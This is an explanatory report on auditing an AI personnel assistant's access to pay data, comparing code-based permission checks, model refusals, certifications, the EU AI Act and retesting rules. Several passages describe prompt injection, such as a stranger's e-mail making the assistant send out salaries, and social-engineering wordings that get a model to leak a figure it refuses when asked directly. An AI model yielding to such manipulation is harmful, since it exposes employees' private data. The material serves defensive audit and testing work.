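Suppose a payroll officer has to approve every change to an employee's bank account. She might approve one without checking it, so an auditor could examine a sample of 25 approvals. The AUASB warns that people can bypass, ignore or override manual controls, so an auditor can't assume that people apply these controls consistently. *ISA 330*, an international auditing standard, requires evidence of how consistently a control operated, and by whom or by what means.

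If a program performs the check instead, the same code runs every time. Auditors therefore often test an automated control once, or once for each kind of case it handles. The PCAOB lets them carry the result into later years through what it calls benchmarking. The first test sets a baseline. The auditor need not repeat the test the next year if she verifies that the control has not changed, and if she continues to test the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations and finds them effective.

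This works well for the personnel assistant's permission check. In the first year, the auditor finds and reads the code that performs the check to see which cases it distinguishes. She then tests an employee's requests for their own record and for those of a current direct report, a former direct report and a colleague. GAO's manual describes a similar test of a check on record numbers, in which the auditor watches a user try to bypass the check and notes whether the system stops the transaction.

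In the second year, the auditor compares the running program with the version she tested and checks who could have changed it. If the program hasn't changed, the earlier results still describe how it handles the cases she tested.

The auditor also has to examine the settings. Insight Magazine gives the example of a program that matches invoices against orders and receipts. If somebody can temporarily raise a $50 limit to $50,000, the control behaves differently even though its code hasn't changed. The pay-record check might have a setting that logs forbidden requests instead of blocking them. If an administrator switched it on for a week in June, tests in May and July would both pass, so she needs the setting's history as well as its current value.

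The check also depends on the list of who manages whom. The PCAOB gives a similar example, an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. It also warns about changes in the business, such as negative amounts in a file whose checks assumed all amounts were positive. The permission check might similarly assume that everyone has one manager. If the company gives staff a second manager for each project, unchanged code could start showing salaries to project leaders who should not see them.

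The PCAOB sets no fixed date for a new baseline. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, puts the usual interval at three years, or sooner after significant configuration changes. The AUASB is stricter and does not accept evidence from earlier periods as showing that a material control worked in the current period. The company can largely avoid this disagreement, because a test program can repeat all 1,440 calls in the table of roles, tools and records before each release.

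### The same test on a model told to refuse

Suppose the pay-record tool returns anyone's record, and the system prompt tells the model never to reveal a colleague's pay. The auditor signs in as an employee and asks what Priya Jones earns. The assistant fetches the record, and the model refuses to disclose the figure. The access claim failed when the assistant fetched the record, so the refusal could support only the flow claim.

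The auditor can't use the refusal as a baseline because, unlike the permission check, the model has no code that would show her how it treats other wordings of the request. This would be true even if the model always gave the same output for the same wording.

The PCAOB's conditions for benchmarking make the contrast clearer.

| Condition | Permission check in code | Model told to refuse |
|---|---|---|
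| The auditor can match the control to a defined program | Yes | No, because no identifiable part of the model contains the rule |
| The control is stable | It changes only with a release or a setting | The provider may replace the model |
| The auditor can examine the data the control depends on | Yes, the manager list and settings | No, because it depends on the whole context, including future e-mails from strangers |

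If the auditor treats the refusal as one random trial, the formula for clean tests gives an upper bound of 95% on the disclosure rate. If she samples 25 refusals, as she might for a manual control, the bound falls to about 11%. Neither bound applies to requests worded differently, such as one from an employee who says she is standing in for her manager.

Observation can also mislead auditors because, as the AUASB warns, their questions may trigger a control that does not operate at other times. For example, a model might refuse a direct question about a salary but include the same figure in a summary for a "budget meeting". Auditors also cannot rely on a year without known leaks, because the PCAOB requires them to test a control directly instead of inferring from an absence of errors that it works.

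The auditor can still report the refusal rate, along with the attacks and the number of attempts. But if the company claims that employees cannot obtain one another's pay, she should record the missing check in code as a design flaw.

### Reviews of access rights

A permission check gives the wrong result if the permissions it reads are wrong, so many organisations review access rights periodically. Someone responsible for the data checks the list of accounts to confirm that each person still needs access. These reviews catch ordinary administrative failures. For example, GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) found that the US tax authority had not consistently removed access to some systems for employees on administrative leave.

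Suppose the company has 2,000 employees. Its payroll database has seven accounts, six for payroll officers and one for the personnel assistant. The reviewer confirms that all six officers still work in payroll and that the assistant needs to read every record. She approves all seven accounts.

If the assistant uses that one account for everybody, though, all 2,000 employees can send requests through it. Checks in the application then determine whether employees can get one another's records, and the database's list of accounts does not show those checks. A former manager might have lost her own database access months ago and still be able to get her old team's salaries through the assistant.

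The reviewer needs a list of accounts and a list of what each person can obtain through the assistant. A test program can produce the second list by signing in as a sample of employees, including people who have recently changed teams or gone on leave, and requesting records they should no longer see. An ordinary permissions report becomes much more informative if the application passes each user's identity to the database.

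The review should also cover the assistant's own powers, such as its tools, connected mailboxes and ability to write to shared folders. A review of users' permissions would not have caught any of the six published flaws.

### Certificates for a managed process

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, an organisation must assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. An outside body audits this management system and certifies it for a stated scope. Certificates normally last three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

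ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An organisation that follows it sets objectives for developing or using AI, assesses the AI's effects on people, and manages its AI systems from design to retirement.

For the personnel assistant, an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor might find that the vendor identified leaks of pay data as a risk, chose access checks to address it and assigned someone to maintain them. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find that the vendor also assessed prompt injection before release. These findings are useful information about the vendor, because a permission check is more likely to survive the next release if somebody is responsible for it.

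Neither certificate shows that the assistant resists attack. An auditor may sample the vendor's security tests to see whether the process works, but doesn't have to attack every product in scope. The vendor could also decide that some risk of injection is acceptable, record the decision properly and keep its certificate.

The company should ask for the scope of any certificate and, for ISO/IEC 27001, the statement of applicability, which lists the chosen controls and the reasons for leaving others out. A certificate that covers only the vendor's data centre is no evidence of how the assistant handles e-mail.

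### Two schemes written for AI

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, offers an AI security certification as an add-on to its general assessments. An outside assessor examines how the applicant has implemented a set of AI-specific requirements. These include security assessments such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue of AI controls with instructions for auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers businesses that build applications on models, including the vendor of the personnel assistant. Several of its controls bear directly on the two claims:

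- AIS-05 has the auditor confirm that security tests cover prompt injection and data exfiltration through the model's output.
- AIS-09 calls for periodic red teaming that includes complex, multilingual and token-level attacks, as well as attacks through images and other media.
- AIS-10 calls for red teaming of unsafe outputs and of agents that take harmful actions.
- AIS-11 has the auditor verify that the provider has formally defined each agent's role, permitted actions and accessible interfaces.

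The guidelines also tell auditors who receive a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 report to check whether its scope covered AI-specific risks. That is probably the first thing the company should check in any general security report.

The table compares the tests behind each document.

| Document | What the assessor examines | Does it call for attacks on the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Description and design of controls on one date | No |
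| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, plus operation over a period | Only if the provider's controls include such tests |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | The management system | Only if the organisation's own process calls for them |
| HITRUST's AI certification | Implementation of AI-specific security requirements | Yes, though the organisation can arrange them |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Controls, test records and corrections | Yes, with independent specialists among the testers |

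The tests under the two AI schemes are more relevant than those under the general ones. But neither ETSI's baseline nor the Cloud Security Alliance's four controls set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts. A vendor that found that 5% of attacks succeeded, recorded the result and made some improvements might satisfy the Alliance's controls. The company therefore needs the red team's report as well as the auditor's.

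### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems will also have a legal duty to secure them against attack. Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

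Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. It does not name prompt injection, but a stranger's e-mail that makes an assistant send out salary data plausibly counts as both a manipulated input and a confidentiality attack. An employee's lie to the assistant is harder to place in these categories, because she is an authorised user.

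The act's list of high-risk uses covers employment systems that are used to recruit staff, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers. Reading pay records is not on the list, so the personnel assistant probably falls outside it if it only answers questions about payslips. It would probably be covered if the company started using it to rank staff for promotion from their appraisals.

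The 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

Article 15 sets no attack success rate, so providers need a more detailed standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. They missed the European Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for its set of AI standards, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for delaying the duties. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*.

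For the listed employment uses, providers assess their own compliance. A declaration that the assistant meets Article 15 therefore doesn't mean an outsider has tested it.

The company also has duties that do not depend on the high-risk label. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations that handle personal data to have security appropriate to the risk. Its examples of suitable measures include a process for regularly testing whether the safeguards work.

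### When evidence expires

An auditor's opinion covers a past date or period. The model report in PCAOB's *AS 2201* warns that controls may become inadequate when conditions change, and the IAASB does not require practitioners to perform further procedures after the date of their report. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for independent assessments at least once a year and for new or updated ones after significant changes. A company whose assistant's prompt can change at any time needs a more precise rule for when to reassess.

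The company can record, with each test result, the code, settings, model version, system prompt, tools, data sources and permission rules that the result depends on. When one of these changes, the company repeats every test that depends on it. The table gives a starting point for the personnel assistant.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that normally remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Attack experiments, ordinary tasks and accuracy of any model-based filter | Access tests in which a program replaces the model |
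| New system prompt | Attack experiments and ordinary tasks | The same access tests |
| New tool | Access tests for that tool, routes out of the system, paired runs and attack experiments | Access tests for unchanged tools, if the new one cannot alter their data or settings |
| New data source | Access tests for its records, search filters, marker-record searches and, if outsiders can write to it, attack experiments | Access tests for other sources, if they share no index or cache with it |
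| New permission code or settings | The full access table, deliberately broken checks and paired runs | Refusal rates of the model on its own |
| Nothing known, but a new attack appears | Attack experiments using that attack, and access tests if it targets ordinary code | Results for other attacks, with their original limits |

The number of extra calls depends on what changes. If the company adds an eleventh tool, its table gains 4 roles × 6 classes of record = 24 cells, or 144 calls at six per cell. If it keeps the original ten tools and adds a seventh class of record, the table gains 4 roles × 10 tools = 40 cells, or 240 calls. A program can make these calls quickly. A new model version requires none of them, but the count of failed attacks restarts.

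Adding a new tool affects the flow claim most, because it can be used together with the existing ones. If the company lets the assistant create calendar events, the tester has to read a pay record and then try to write its contents to the calendar. Testing the calendar tool alone would miss a leak like the one in Gemini.

A new data source may need attack experiments even if it adds no secrets. For example, a folder of public policy documents needs them if suppliers can edit the documents.

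Running a full attack experiment after every small edit to the system prompt would be impractical because these edits are frequent. The company could run a fixed set of past attacks after each edit and use adaptive attackers only when it introduces a new model or tool, and at regular intervals, such as once a quarter. The fixed set is only a static benchmark, but it can show that an edit has reopened an old weakness.

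None of this works if the company doesn't know that something has changed. It should ask the model's provider to keep the version fixed and to give notice before replacing it. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests checking that logs record the version of the deployed application and track calls to the model. These records let a reviewer match a test result to the system that produced it. If the provider won't commit to a fixed version, the company should date its attack results and treat them as a record of how the assistant behaved on that date.
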